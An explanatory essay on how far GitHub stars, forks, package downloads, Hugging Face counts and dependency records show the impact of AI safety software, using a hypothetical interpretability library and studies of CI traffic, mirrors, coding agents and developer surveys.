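# Software downloads, repository stars and tool usage as indicators of research impact

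## Stars, forks, downloads and dependents, and what they are asked to show

AI safety researchers publish a lot of software. Some of it accompanies a paper and lets others rerun the experiments, and some consists of general tools for similar research. Much of it is on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. A project's page shows how many people have starred it, how many have copied it and, for some projects, how many other projects rely on it. The public servers from which people install software also record downloads. These numbers are free and public, which makes them appealing as evidence that a piece of research matters. The strength of that evidence depends on what each number counts and how closely that matches what an evaluator wants to know.

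Interpretability tools, one of the two kinds of tool that matter most here, are software for examining or changing what happens inside a trained AI model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers before it produces the next word. TransformerLens, a Python library, loads an open model such as GPT-2 and lets a researcher save, edit or replace its activations while it runs.

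An evaluation tool tests a model from the outside by scoring what it does. According to *Evals* (2025), a page in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, an annual survey of the field, the purpose is to check whether a model has a certain capability or propensity, such as the ability to complete a long and complex task without help.

### One library and its first users

Suppose two researchers write a small interpretability library in Python and call it Peephole. They put it in a repository, which GitHub's *About repositories* defines as a place for code, files and each file's revision history. Anyone who opens a public repository can read the current code and earlier versions.

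On release day, one of the researchers posts a link on a forum. Ana follows it, thinks the library looks useful and stars the repository. According to GitHub's *Saving repositories with stars*, a star makes a repository easy to find again and shows appreciation to its maintainer. Anyone can see who has starred a public repository. Many of GitHub's rankings also depend on star counts, so early stars can bring later visitors. Ana may never run the library, but her star will stay until she removes it.

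Ben wants to study a model that Peephole does not support. He forks the repository, which gives him his own copy, then adds the missing code and proposes the change to the two owners. GitHub's *About forks* lists this kind of contribution as one reason to fork, along with experimenting without affecting the original and trying new directions that might become independent projects. The fork count goes up when Ben makes the copy, even if he never writes any code.

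To make installation easy, the researchers also upload Peephole to a package registry, a public server that holds ready-to-install software. The usual registry for Python is PyPI, the Python Package Index. When Chen installs Peephole with a one-line command, PyPI sends the files to her computer and the download count rises by one. If she installs it on a second computer, the count rises again. Her lab also uses continuous integration (CI), automated testing that often reinstalls a project's packages after every change to the code. Each of those installations can add another download even though no one new is using Peephole.

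Chen's lab likes the library, and its next project names Peephole in the file that lists the packages it needs to run, which makes the project a dependent of Peephole. GitHub finds dependents by reading such files automatically. According to GitHub's *About the dependency graph*, GitHub lists only public repositories as dependents, and a project's page shows a "Used by" box only once more than 100 repositories depend on the package. A company that ran all its private tests through Peephole would not appear in the list.

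"Usage counts" is a convenient but loose name for stars, forks, downloads and dependents, because people can add to these counts without using the software, as Ana did.

### Why evaluators look at them

The usual academic measures fit AI safety research badly. Much of the work comes out as code or posts, and for its 2025 edition the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety scraped more than 3,000 links from the preprint server arXiv, the forum LessWrong, blogs, conferences and lists of alignment publications. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) notes a widespread practice of uploading papers quickly and avoiding peer review. Citations are an unreliable fallback because papers cite software inconsistently. In 2016 Howison and Bullard examined 90 biology articles. According to the summary in Mockus's *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (2026), 65% of the articles mentioned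 software, and 43% of the 286 mentions were wholly informal. The true gap is probably wider, because such studies cover only the software that a paper mentions and so likely overestimate citation relative to use, as *Best practices in software citation* (2026) points out. Some omissions are also intentional, and *A Practical Primer on Software Citation in Research* (2026) answers "No" when asked whether researchers should cite every piece of software they use. Biology articles from a decade ago are an imperfect guide to AI safety, but a library that supports dozens of papers can end up with few citations, and a public count that exists for every project looks like a way to fill that gap.

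### From attention to impact

The effects an evaluator wants to know about usually happen long after a click. For Peephole to affect the safety of an AI system, someone has to notice it, try it, keep using it and produce a result with it. The result then has to survive testing, and somebody has to change how they build or check an AI system because of it. Any of these steps can fail, including the early ones. Open Source Guides' *Why measure anything?*, a handbook page for people who run software projects, notes that a project that reaches the front page of Hacker News, a news site popular with programmers, will probably get a spike of visitors, few of whom go on to use it.

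| Link in the chain | What it would look like for Peephole | Usage count taken there |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the tool | Ana reads the forum post | Stars |
| Someone tries it | Chen installs it; Ben modifies a copy | Downloads, forks |
| Someone uses it repeatedly | Chen's lab builds a project on it | Dependents, and downloads to a lesser degree |
| Someone produces a result with it | The lab claims to have found how a model does arithmetic | None |
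| The result survives testing | Another group checks the claim on new inputs and it holds | None |
| The result changes how an AI system is built or checked | A developer adds a check before release | None |

Stars belong at the top of the table because of why people give them. In *What's in a GitHub Star?*, Borges and Valente (2018) e-mailed one recent stargazer from each of 4,370 of GitHub's 5,000 most-starred repositories to ask why they had starred it. Of the 791 who replied, 52.5% wanted to show appreciation, 51.1% wanted a bookmark, and only 36.7% mentioned that they used the project or had used it (a reply could fall into several categories). Some stars therefore reflect use, but nobody can tell which ones from the total. The sample came from very popular projects. A specialised interpretability library might get a larger share of its stars from people who work with it, but we can't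 tell from this survey.

Forks are harder to classify. Ben did real work on the library in his fork, but another visitor might fork it just to keep a copy. One would have to open a fork to see whether its owner had tried the library or only noticed it.

A download shows that a computer requested the files, but not what happened next. *8 ideas for measuring your open source software usage* gives the example of a person who runs into problems and abandons the software, and whose download looks the same as anyone else's. A steady monthly total is also ambiguous, because it could come from a loyal group that reinstalls the library with every new project or from newcomers who each try it once. The person may not even know that the package exists. If a popular package came to depend on Peephole, everyone who installed that package would also download Peephole. In *Measuring What Matters in the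 Age of AI*, a review of how people measure research software, Malviya-Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2026) warn that a million downloads driven by such indirect dependencies reveal little about whether a package advanced any specific research.

Of these counts, dependents come closest to showing sustained use, because developers have listed the library as something their own code needs. But the listing stays in the project's files after the lab has moved on to something else.

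None of the four measures shows anything further along the chain than this, mainly because people star, fork, install and declare dependencies before they have a result. Chen's installation adds one to the total whether or not her experiment leads to a discovery. A sceptic checking the lab's claim about arithmetic will probably install Peephole to do it, so a failed replication raises the download count as much as a successful one. A developer who adds a safety check because of the finding may have read only the paper, or may write the check in private code. In either case, no public count changes.

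The list of dependents is more informative than the count, which gives Chen's project the same weight as a student's homework. If a repository on the list holds the code for a paper, a reader can find the paper and judge it, but the reader is then evaluating research in the ordinary way.

Software cannot yet link code to papers reliably. Mockus linked a near-complete archive of public code to two large databases of scientific papers in a graph of 71.1 million connections, partly to see which software enables published science. The links from papers to the software they name were too sparse to rank anything, and the graph recovered none of the 65 relevant cases in a human-annotated benchmark. He counted dependents instead, but called this a proxy because the dependents came from all public code and were not necessarily scientific.

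### Popular, useful, or progressing

People can use a high count to support three different claims. The first is that the tool is popular, meaning that many people know of it and have shown some interest. The second is that it is useful to researchers because it makes work they want to do faster, cheaper or possible. The third and most ambitious is that the research program behind the tool is progressing, in that it yields new findings that survive testing or methods that do a stated job better than the alternatives.

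Malviya-Thakur and colleagues distinguish metrics from constructs. A metric is a defined computation that anyone can repeat, such as the number of stars on a repository. A construct is the abstract property that somebody cares about, such as scientific impact. Collecting more counts does not establish that a metric is a valid sign of a construct. Stars are decent evidence of popularity if real people gave them freely, but fake stars are bought and sold. Dependents, and perhaps downloads sustained over a long period, are some evidence of usefulness. Evaluators need to look at the findings to judge progress.

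A tool can be useful to researchers even when their research program makes no progress. The introduction to TransformerLens gives separate aims for the library and for mechanistic interpretability, the field it serves. The field's aim is to reverse engineer the algorithms that a model learned in training, while the library's is to make the gap between having an idea for an experiment and seeing the result as small as possible. A library could fully achieve its own aim without advancing the field's. Faster experiments help the researchers who run them, but if the method behind the experiments is misleading, they also produce misleading results sooner.

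Input attribution is a similar case. These methods score each word of a model's input by how much it contributed to the output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) notes that people commonly use them to debug a model's failures and look for biases, which makes them useful by any everyday standard. It also cites studies showing that popular versions were insensitive to variations in the model and that the methods disagreed with one another. An explanation that barely changes when someone alters the model can't reveal much about that model. Yet each installation of an attribution package still adds one to its download count, just as it did before those studies appeared.

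The tool can also work well while its users pursue a different goal. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes researchers who tackle concrete safety problems with lightweight techniques and do not pursue complete reverse-engineering. Two of these techniques are steering, which pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction to change its behavior, and probing, which trains a small classifier to read some property off the activations. Both need access to activations, which a library like Peephole provides. If its users switched to this kind of work, its downloads might well rise without anyone getting closer to the goal the two researchers wrote it for. That could be a very good outcome for AI safety, but it would not be evidence for the original program.

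Research teams can also make progress with in-house software, which has no public star or download count. Anthropic, for example, built a tool called Garcon for its own researchers. The core features of TransformerLens borrow heavily from Garcon's interface. A former Anthropic interpretability researcher wrote the library out of frustration with the open-source tools available outside the company. Because findings made with in-house tools don't add to any public count, a low count is poor evidence against a research program. PyPI does not show download totals to its visitors. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* gives as one reason that a heavily downloaded project is not necessarily good, nor a rarely downloaded one necessarily bad.

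## What server logs and dependency records count

Download figures come from server logs, and lists of dependents come from project files. Both record a narrow event fairly accurately, but many things change how often that event happens without changing how many people use the software. Most of them affect Chen's installation of Peephole, the imaginary interpretability library.

### From the command to the log

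When a user types `pip install peephole`, pip, Python's standard installer, works out which version suits the computer and what other packages that version needs. It then checks for each file in its cache, a folder of earlier downloads on the user's disk. If the file is there, pip doesn't request it from PyPI and the download count doesn't rise. An ordinary user therefore adds about one download per version, as Loïc Estève noted in his 2025 talk *PyPI in the face*. Estève helps maintain scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, and he spent much of the talk on figures for it that he could not explain.

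Caching skews download counts towards projects that release often, because a new version is never in the cache. According to one participant in *PyPI downloads statistics and continuous integration*, a thread on the Python community's forum, the code checker Ruff releases so often that it gets a disproportionate number of downloads, while people mostly install slower-moving packages, such as flake8, another code checker, from their caches.

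If the file is not in the cache, pip requests it from the package server set on Chen's computer. At some organisations this is a mirror, a private copy of PyPI kept for security or reliability. The mirror fetches each new release once and then serves it to everyone in the organisation. Mirrors do not report those later downloads to PyPI, according to PyPI Stats' *FAQs*, the help page of a site that publishes download figures. A lab of sixty people behind a mirror might add only one download to PyPI's count. A mirror that copies everything also adds a download for each package that nobody there will install.

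Mirrors therefore probably hide some use of popular packages and inflate the counts of obscure ones. In one day's data from the forum thread, the mirroring program bandersnatch made only 0.23% of about 1.85 billion downloads. But for skore, a new library from Estève's employer, it made 771 of the 2,214 downloads he listed for March 2025, more than the installers pip and uv combined. For a recently released interpretability library, the share of downloads made by mirrors is probably closer to skore's than to the overall figure.

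Without a mirror, the request goes to Fastly, a delivery network that holds copies of PyPI's files. Fastly sends Chen the file and logs the download. In *Publicly Queryable Statistics*, Stufft (2016) announced Linehaul, a program that sends every such download event to BigQuery, a Google database service where anyone with an account can query the records. In the version that PyPI's *linehaul* page describes, each new log triggers a function that parses it and adds its contents to the public dataset. Chen's row gives the time, the project, the version, the installer and her version of Python, none of which identifies her.

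Her command also adds rows for every package that Peephole needs and she does not already have. Estève gives the example of six, a small package that helps code run on both Python 2 and Python 3. It was among the 20 most downloaded packages in 2025, long after Python 2 had reached its end of life. This is not good evidence that people still care about Python 2, because a date-handling package still requires six, and several very popular packages require the date-handling package.

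### From the log to a published figure

PyPI does not show these totals on its project pages. The Python Packaging User Guide doubts that they are useful and gives two other reasons for leaving them out. A constantly changing number would force the delivery network to refresh its stored copies of the pages more often, and the counts are "highly inaccurate" because of caches, mirrors, scripts that inflate them and old faults in the data. The worst of these faults lasted until 26 July 2018. Linehaul kept running out of memory and restarting, which lost so many records that earlier totals are too low by about a factor of ten. A chart that crosses that date therefore shows a jump in downloads that was not caused by a rise in use.

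Other sites calculate download figures from the dataset using their own rules. PyPI Stats leaves four known mirror programs out of its cumulative counts but includes downloads by continuous integration (CI) systems, because it has no easy way to identify them. Pepy lets paying customers filter out CI downloads. According to Estève, Pepy's figures are higher because PyPI Stats counts only downloads made with pip, while other sites count every installer. The PyPI Stats help page lists only the removal of mirrors, so it isn't clear whether the site also excludes other installers.

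The choice of which installers to count can matter a lot for a small package. Skore's download count for March 2025 is 2,214 with all the installers Estève listed, 1,443 without bandersnatch, and 306 with pip alone. For a big package the gap can be small. In an example from the Python Packaging User Guide, the testing tool pytest had 26.2 million downloads in 30 days, of which 24.3 million came through pip. A pip-only rule would probably exclude more today, since uv accounted for 23% of all downloads on the day covered by the forum data. Comparisons between two libraries should at least use figures from the same site.

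### One busy project and a hundred researchers

Suppose a project depends on a software package called Peephole. Its developers make 20 code changes a day for 30 days, and each change triggers six test jobs that each install Peephole in a fresh environment. Over the same 30 days, 100 researchers install Peephole once each. A university course with 40 students also uses it in hosted notebooks, which are web pages that run code on a temporary machine and reinstall the package every session. Each student opens the notebook 12 times.

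| Source | Calculation | Downloads in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| One project's tests | 6 jobs × 20 changes × 30 days | 3,600 |
| Researchers | 100 people × 1 installation | 100 |
| Course | 40 students × 12 sessions | 480 |
| Total | | 4,180 |

The 100 researchers account for just over 2% of all downloads, and the single project downloads Peephole 36 times as often as all of them together. If the project's developers turned on caching for their tests, which often takes one line in a settings file, the total could fall to about 580. If Peephole's owners released a new version every week and every researcher upgraded each time, the researchers' downloads would roughly quadruple. The number of users would stay the same in both cases.

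The practice behind this extreme case is common. Participants in the forum thread explained that many test machines exist only for the length of a job and have no lasting cache. One participant, who helps run some large testing systems, said that they keep a caching proxy in each cloud region because it makes tests faster and more reliable. Small projects with minimal setups are less likely to do this, and the same participant suspected that most of the traffic comes from these projects.

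### How well the dataset separates machines from people

The public dataset has a CI field, which seems to be what an evaluator needs. Pip has reported it since version 19.1 and uv since March 2024, so the great majority of PyPI downloads now come from installers that can report it. These installers set the field when they find environment variables, such as `CI` or `BUILD_ID`, that testing services usually define.

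Estimates from this field vary widely. One participant in the forum thread checked the recording of a conference talk and found a slide that put CI at 27% of PyPI's traffic on a single day. Another had recalled the figure as more than 80%. CI's monthly share was 10–30% for Wagtail, a system for building websites, and 20–50% for FastAPI, a library for building web services. Estève found 10–15% for scikit-learn.

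Automated jobs may also account for many of the other 85–90% of scikit-learn's downloads. The library had about 100 million downloads a month, while its website had 1.2 million unique visitors. When Estève looked at one day in May 2025, more than half of the downloads came from Amazon Linux, an operating system that mostly runs on Amazon's cloud servers. The most downloaded scikit-learn release of 2025 was one from Christmas Day 2021, which he traced to an outdated Python version, 3.7, still running on those servers. His best guess, which he called highly hypothetical, was that the downloads came from automated cloud jobs, perhaps ones that rebuild a whole software environment from scratch. Such jobs can easily run without setting any variable that marks them as CI.

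The same applies to the course in the example. A CI filter would remove the 3,600 test downloads, but unless the notebook service sets one of the variables, the students' 480 downloads would remain and make up 83% of the rest. The filter therefore gives a minimum count of automated downloads, and the remaining downloads are an unknown mixture.

A single installation can produce several downloads. In May 2025, scikit-learn had 102 million downloads and joblib, a package it needs, had 87 million, though one would expect joblib to have at least as many. One possible explanation, according to Estève, is that pip sometimes downloads many versions of a package while searching for one compatible with everything else. On conda, a separate distribution system, joblib had more downloads, as expected.

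One unknown user can also account for most of a small package's downloads. In *Package in PyPI suddenly getting huge increase in downloads?* (2023), the maintainer of wakepy reported that its downloads had risen from the usual 20 to 40 a day to 273, then 1,591, then 5,402 on successive days in March. Nearly all came from Windows machines running Python 3.11. Participants in the discussion found no new package depending on wakepy that could plausibly explain the surge, and downloads soon returned to normal. One participant guessed that a corporation had deployed an application across its network. That would be real use, but the peak day equalled about six months of ordinary downloads.

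Counts for large packages can also spike briefly. Daily installations of OpenAI's Codex from npm, the main JavaScript registry, rose from about 1 million to between 13 and 46 million during one week in May 2026, then fell straight back, according to Amplifying's *npm downloads*, a page on coding tools.

### How Hugging Face counts models

Interpretability researchers also share trained models, often on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets. A model can consist of many files, so counting requests for every file would exaggerate its use. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the server instead counts every request for one or a few "query files" per model. The default is a small settings file, usually `config.json`.

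GET requests, which fetch the file, and HEAD requests, which ask only for details such as its size, both count as downloads. A program that checks whether its stored copy is current can therefore add to the figure without downloading anything. The rule can also miss real downloads. A reply in the company forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?* explains that custom code which fetches only the weights, the numbers that a model learned in training, does not request the query file. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the small networks that split a model's activations into features, could show a count of zero for this reason if they are released in an unusual format, even if colleagues use them daily.

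Hugging Face counts some formats differently. GGUF, a format that packs a model into a single file, has no separate query file, so Hugging Face counts every GGUF file downloaded. Somebody who copies a repository with eight versions of a model would add eight downloads. Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats* describes a rule for datasets that is closer to counting people, since all files that go to one internet address within five minutes count as one download. Download counts for models and datasets are therefore not directly comparable. In *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a user who recorded the "all time" totals daily also found that some went down, which a cumulative count should never do.

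### How GitHub finds dependents

GitHub reads two kinds of file in each repository: manifests, which list the packages a project requires, and lock files, which record the exact versions selected. Because the code for many packages is on GitHub, the company can also infer which repository produces which package, as GitHub's *Secure at every step* (2020) explains. If Chen's manifest names Peephole, GitHub can then connect her repository to Peephole's, but it doesn't observe whether a program runs Peephole.

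A repository's administrators can switch off the dependency graph. GitHub shows the "Used by" box only if the package's registry entry links to the public repository that holds its source, so without that link Peephole's box would not appear, however many projects used it. If a repository publishes several packages, the box covers only one. According to GitHub's *Exploring the dependencies of a repository*, the counts are approximate and may not match the list beneath them.

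Dependency records often miss research code because many researchers never write a manifest. A notebook that begins with an installation command works without one. The search for wakepy's unknown users, for example, found a video tool that mentioned wakepy only in its installation instructions and so would never appear in dependency data.

### What coding agents do to the counts

Coding agents are AI systems that write and change code with little step-by-step direction. They install packages, run tests and start new projects, all of which can raise the counts.

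Khosravani and Mockus (2026) provide the broadest count of AI coding agents' activity in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*. They searched more than 180 million repositories for agents' bot accounts, signatures in the messages attached to commits (saved changes to the code), tags in author names, and settings files. Among the 315,426 projects with at least one detectable agent commit between December 2025 and April 2026, agents' share of commits rose from 1.6% in December to 6.7% in March. The calculation excludes older kinds of bot. Because it also excludes projects with no detected agent commits, the detected share across all open-source code must be lower.

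Agents probably do more work than searches detect. In the October 2025 data, a search for the bot account of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found 28,154 commits. Searching for message signatures as well raised the count to 850,157, about 30 times as many. Some tools leave almost no trace. In the December 2024 data, 28,909 projects had a settings file for Cursor, an AI code editor, but the search attributed no commits to it. An evaluator therefore can't simply subtract the agents' contribution from a package's downloads or dependents.

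More commits mean more test runs, and so more downloads. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and estimated that successive AI tools, up to autonomous agents, together increased commits by 180%. If the busy project in the example sped up by that much and tested every change, it would go from 20 changes a day to 56, and its downloads of Peephole would rise from 3,600 to 10,080, though it would still be one project. Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate increase in new apps across four app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage. Development activity can evidently grow a lot without any increase in the use of finished software.

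Package registries report a surge in automated use. The Eclipse Foundation's *Open infrastructure is not free*, a joint statement from 2025, attributes the surge to generative and agentic AI and describes the usage as often wasteful. The Rust Foundation, in a 2026 announcement, puts downloads across public registries at close to 10 trillion in 2025 and describes a sharp rise in AI-driven demand. The registries are seeking money to cover their costs, so they have some reason to stress the burden.

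*Data deep dive #1* from Probabl, the company where Estève works, found that download growth sped up for ten popular data-science libraries after coding agents came on the market. The timing at most suggests that agents were the cause. Because all ten libraries share the rise, it is a poor reason to credit any one of them with greater impact. The same applies to an interpretability library whose downloads doubled over the period.

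AI agents can also add dependents. Khosravani and Mockus found that 19 of 28 sampled projects using the agent OpenHands had adopted it within 30 days of the project's creation. Each new public repository with a manifest can become a dependent of several packages, even if its owner abandons it a week later. *PyPI packages are increasing rapidly* (2026) reports 30% more package versions published per week than in 2025 and attributes the rise to AI. Mirrors fetch new releases automatically, so those versions will get some downloads even if nobody uses them.

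A harder problem is that a dependent may no longer reflect a developer's choice. Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* that an agent can select and combine packages without the human knowing which ones it used. In their economic model, developers invest in building a package before they know how good it will be, then decide whether to share it. Users pick a package and use it either directly or through an agent. Agents make software easier to use, which encourages more of it, but maintainers earn rewards such as reputation and consulting work from people who deal with the project directly. If those rewards shrink fast enough, fewer developers share their work and users end up worse off. If only professional developers use agents to build software, and end users still deal with projects directly, the model instead predicts more and better open-source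 packages.

Downloads of Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for styling web pages, kept rising on npm while its creator reported that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%. The comparison begins before coding agents were common, so chatbots that answered people's questions may explain much of the drop. A similar drop in documentation visits would be worrying for a research library, because its authors often use the documentation to explain when the method fails.

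### Use that leaves no public record

Most of the errors described so far inflate the counts, but the counts also miss some kinds of use. The list of dependents omits private repositories, and if Chen copies Peephole's code from GitHub and installs that copy, PyPI records no download. Conda installations are counted separately, and PyPI Stats leaves them out because the data is not available in the same detail.

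Copied code is harder still to trace. Suppose Ben pastes a function from Peephole into his own project, or has an agent do it. His project now uses Peephole's code, but no manifest lists the library and no server sends a package. Mockus cites research on security flaws that spread between projects through this kind of copying.

Server logs and dependency records omit in-house tools like Anthropic's Garcon. Such use usually becomes known only when somebody asks about it. Mockus summarises a study in which Howison and Herbsleb (2011) traced the software behind three scientific papers by hand, with the help of 28 interviews. They found analysis libraries and simulation code that researchers routinely relied on but never cited.

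## What surveys, interviews and grant documents say about how people read the counts

Researchers have questioned developers who choose software and scientists who write it to learn how they interpret download totals, because server logs don't record this. The two groups want different things from the counts. A developer who comes across Peephole wants to know whether it is safe to build on. Its owners may want to know who uses it, or to persuade a funder to pay for another year of work.

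### How developers use the counts to choose software

In their e-mail survey of March 2017, Borges and Valente also asked people whether they considered the number of stars before using or contributing to a project. Of the 777 people who answered this question, 73% said yes, 23.3% said no, and the rest gave unclear answers.

The people who said yes varied in how much weight they gave stars. About a quarter of them, or 19% of everyone who answered, said stars had a high influence on their decision. A slightly larger group considered stars alongside other factors, such as recent activity or documentation quality, and about a third didn't elaborate. One respondent noticed only orders of magnitude, such as hundreds of stars versus thousands.

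Borges and Valente's sampling method probably raised the 73%. They wrote to the latest person to have starred each repository, so everyone they asked had given a star within the previous six months. People who never star anything, and who may pay less attention to stars, had no chance to answer. Only 18.8% of those who received the e-mail replied. The stated margin of error, about three percentage points, allows for chance but not for either of these problems. The question also combined using a project with contributing to it, although 8.8% of those who said yes look at stars before using a project but not before contributing.

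The survey is also more than nine years old. In 2017 a person normally chose the package, but a coding agent may now choose it. Sellers now offer stars very cheaply in bulk, so developers who know this have a reason to discount star counts. A new survey might find that fewer people rely on stars, or that they rely on them for fewer decisions.

Even in 2017, people who relied on stars often read a meaning into them that the givers hadn't intended. One respondent thought stars were the best quick indication of whether a package was ready for production. Another had starred a repository because it looked nice. Respondents mentioned appreciation and bookmarking more often than use, and only 63 of the 404 who had bookmarked a repository also mentioned using it. Some of the others may have used it without saying so, since the question was open-ended.

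*Cross-Ecosystem Packages As Multilingual* (2026) cites the finding that three in four developers consider stars, and concludes that stars are a widely used proxy for adoption and reputation. The finding may explain why people use the proxy, but it doesn't show that stars track adoption or reputation. Developers could all check the star count before choosing a library and still adopt libraries with few stars. *Evolving Collaboration, Dependencies, and Use in the Rust Open Source Software Ecosystem* (2022) treats downloads as a technical measure of use and stars as a sign of visibility. It notes that a library that does background work for other programs can have many downloads and few stars.

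Later surveys also found that developers pay attention to popularity. For *What are the characteristics of highly-selected packages?*, Mujahid, Abdalkareem and Shihab (2022) contacted 895 JavaScript developers whose packages relied on unusually many others, reasoning that they had often had to choose packages. The 118 who replied rated 17 factors from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). Documentation had the highest average, 4.64, followed by downloads at 4.30 and stars at 3.97. The number of projects using the package averaged only 3.19, and forks came last at 2.12.

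Dependents scored far below downloads and stars, which is odd because a dependent is better evidence that somebody has built something with the package. The ranking may differ in Python, the language of most interpretability tools, because PyPI doesn't show download totals.

Mujahid and colleagues then compared 2,527 packages and found that those with many dependents also tended to have more downloads and stars. This supports the survey less than it appears to, because each dependent generates downloads of the package it needs. Dependents and downloads would therefore rise together even if no developer looked at either count.

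*Dependency Update Strategies and Package Characteristics* (2023) summarises another survey, of 115 developers, in which popularity, licence and cost were among the factors in choosing a library. Teams often left the choice to their more skilled members, who are presumably better able to judge the code.

Developers may not act on the counts in the way they say they do. Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, tested developers' behaviour by adding stars to 100 repositories chosen at random from 622 that belonged to new Python packages. Depending on the group, the median treated repository ended up with 19 or 69 more stars than the untreated ones. Three months later, Shen and Sood detected no effect on downloads, forks or other activity. In a second experiment, they used a script to raise the median download count of a random set of packages from about 20 to 100, again with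 no detectable effect.

Both results are compatible with the surveys. Someone who notices only orders of magnitude won't be very impressed by 69 stars, and a new package may have so few visitors that hardly anyone sees them. Even fewer people would have seen the extra downloads, because PyPI doesn't show the totals. Shen and Sood also accept that a larger increase might have had an effect, and that their experiments could have missed a small one. Still, I wouldn't expect a small interpretability library to gain many users just because it has 40 more stars than another.

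### Why project owners think their stars grew

In May 2017, Borges and Valente surveyed the owner or most active contributor of popular repositories, which they had sorted into four groups by how quickly their stars had grown over the previous year. They asked each person to explain the growth, and 115 of the 345 people they contacted replied.

| Typical growth in stars over a year | Replies | Most common explanation | People who gave it |
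|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (20%) | 26 | Little or no work on the project | 14 |
| Moderate (64%) | 33 | Active promotion | 15 |
| Fast (219%) | 34 | Active promotion | 22 |
| Viral (1,317%) | 22 | Successful posts on social media | 16 |

Most of the social media posts behind viral growth were on Hacker News. Six of the 22 people with viral projects mentioned the quality of the code or documentation, and three mentioned that the project was useful.

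One of the viral repositories, the source code of the Apollo 11 guidance computer, gained 19,270 stars in two weeks. The code is of great historical interest, but few of the people who starred it can have had a practical use for it. Another, a library that recognises words in images, gained 6,888 stars in one week, and many programmers could use it. Both repositories are in the same growth group, so the shape of the growth curve doesn't distinguish a useful tool from a curiosity.

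Owners can see when a post reached the front page and when the stars arrived, so their explanations of sudden growth are fairly credible. Explanations of gradual growth involve more guesswork, and three of the 26 owners of slow-growing projects said they didn't know the reason. The survey also didn't compare promoted projects with equally good unpromoted ones, and promotion may work best for projects that people would have liked anyway.

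Borges and Valente advise open-source projects to invest in marketing and to compare their stars with those of competitors, but they also warn researchers that choosing projects by stars favours those with successful marketing. This problem becomes more serious as more project owners follow the advice. Some people buy stars, and *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) lists making a project look established and improving a developer's job prospects among the reported motives.

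### What scientists say about credit for software

Scientists find usage counts attractive partly because they get little credit for software in papers. According to Mockus, the uncited software that Howison and Herbsleb traced through their 2011 interviews included SBGrid, a distribution of scientific programs that served more than 140 labs. The interviews covered the software behind only three papers, in physics, structural biology and microbiology, so they can't show how common such cases are.

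Howison and Herbsleb concluded that scientists build their reputations by publishing on research topics and gain little from the use or maintenance of their software. They predicted that this would produce too many independent packages and too little collaborative software. Suppose Ben has written a useful extension to Peephole. His work would be hard to see if he contributed it to the original library, but if he releases it as a separate package, he can publish a paper about it under his own name. The field then has two packages to maintain and two sets of stars, though the research is the same either way.

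In a later study, *Incentives and Integration In Scientific Software Production*, Howison and Herbsleb (2013) looked for improvements that outsiders had made to BLAST, a major tool for comparing genetic sequences, and interviewed the people who made them. They found that academic credit was a powerful motive for the work. If credit affects what scientists build, rewarding downloads or stars would probably affect it too.

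*Guiding Development Work Across a Software Ecosystem by Visualizing Usage Data* (2020) argues for giving scientists usage data about their software. Scientists who can see that people need their software have a reason to keep maintaining it, and they can focus on the functions people use most. For credit, the paper proposes showing a package's use together with the publications it made possible. Usage data alone would give scientists credit for installations regardless of what anyone did with them.

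### How tool makers use the figures with funders

The most direct evidence on funding comes from *Best practices to evaluate the impact of biomedical research software* (Afiaz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 48 participants in a software programme run by the US National Cancer Institute. Of these, 73% said that evaluating the use and impact of their software had given them new ideas for development, and 54% said it had helped to justify funding. The main obstacles to doing more evaluation were lack of time (68%) and money (57%), and 27% didn't know which methods to use.

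We can't tell from the 54% which figures helped. The question was about impact evaluations in general, so one developer might have been thinking of downloads and another of citations or a user survey. The answers also reflect what developers believed, and funders might have had other reasons for approving an application. We would have to read the applications and award decisions to know what the developers claimed and what the funders inferred. We also can't infer how AI safety funders reason from a survey of one cancer programme, since they support a much younger field with different publication habits.

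Afiaz and colleagues asked developers what they wanted to measure but couldn't. The answers included what users do with the results, the share of the assumed user base that actually uses the tool, the collaborations it had supported, and users' frustration. Star and download counts would show none of these. Such information is much closer than the counts to what a funder would need to know before concluding that a tool had helped research.

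Afiaz and colleagues suggest looking at returning users or at how often people launch the program, rather than relying on total downloads. Some of their examples of misleading totals come from Bioconductor, a large collection of packages for analysing biological data. Every package there gets a background level of downloads, even if nobody supports it any longer. A new package with 250 downloads in its first year is at about that level, though the figure might look like a modest success in a grant report.

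Scientists use affy, an older Bioconductor package, to analyse microarrays, a technology for measuring gene activity. Newer methods have largely replaced microarrays, yet affy had twice as many downloads in 2021 as in 2011. Afiaz and colleagues suggest that administrators may still install it on servers from old lists of standard packages. They also consider whether people are actually using it, either to test early ideas on existing microarray data or after switching from packages that lost support. Under any of these explanations, the doubling didn't mean that microarray research was advancing.

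Installation counts can also greatly understate use, as when a hospital installs a tool for searching patient records once and then gives accounts to many staff. Afiaz and colleagues therefore advise funders to compare a tool only with others of a similar kind. An interpretability library that researchers reinstall for every experiment needs a different measure from a website that lets them browse a model's features without installing anything.

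In a second part of the study, they inspected 44 research tools by hand to see whether visible features, such as documentation and a Twitter account, were associated with greater use. They used the number of papers that mentioned a tool in their text as a proxy for its use. Tools with extensive documentation, ways to contact the developers, a Twitter presence or badges reporting on software tests had more mentions. But older tools had had more time to be mentioned, and after the analysis adjusted for age, only extensive ways of giving feedback still had a statistically significant association with mentions.

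There is little evidence that a grant for documentation or social media would increase use. As Afiaz and colleagues acknowledge, developers with the time and money to promote a tool may also have had more resources to build it well. The measure of use is also rough. The database finds software names automatically, so it can confuse two tools with the same name, and a paper can mention software without using it.

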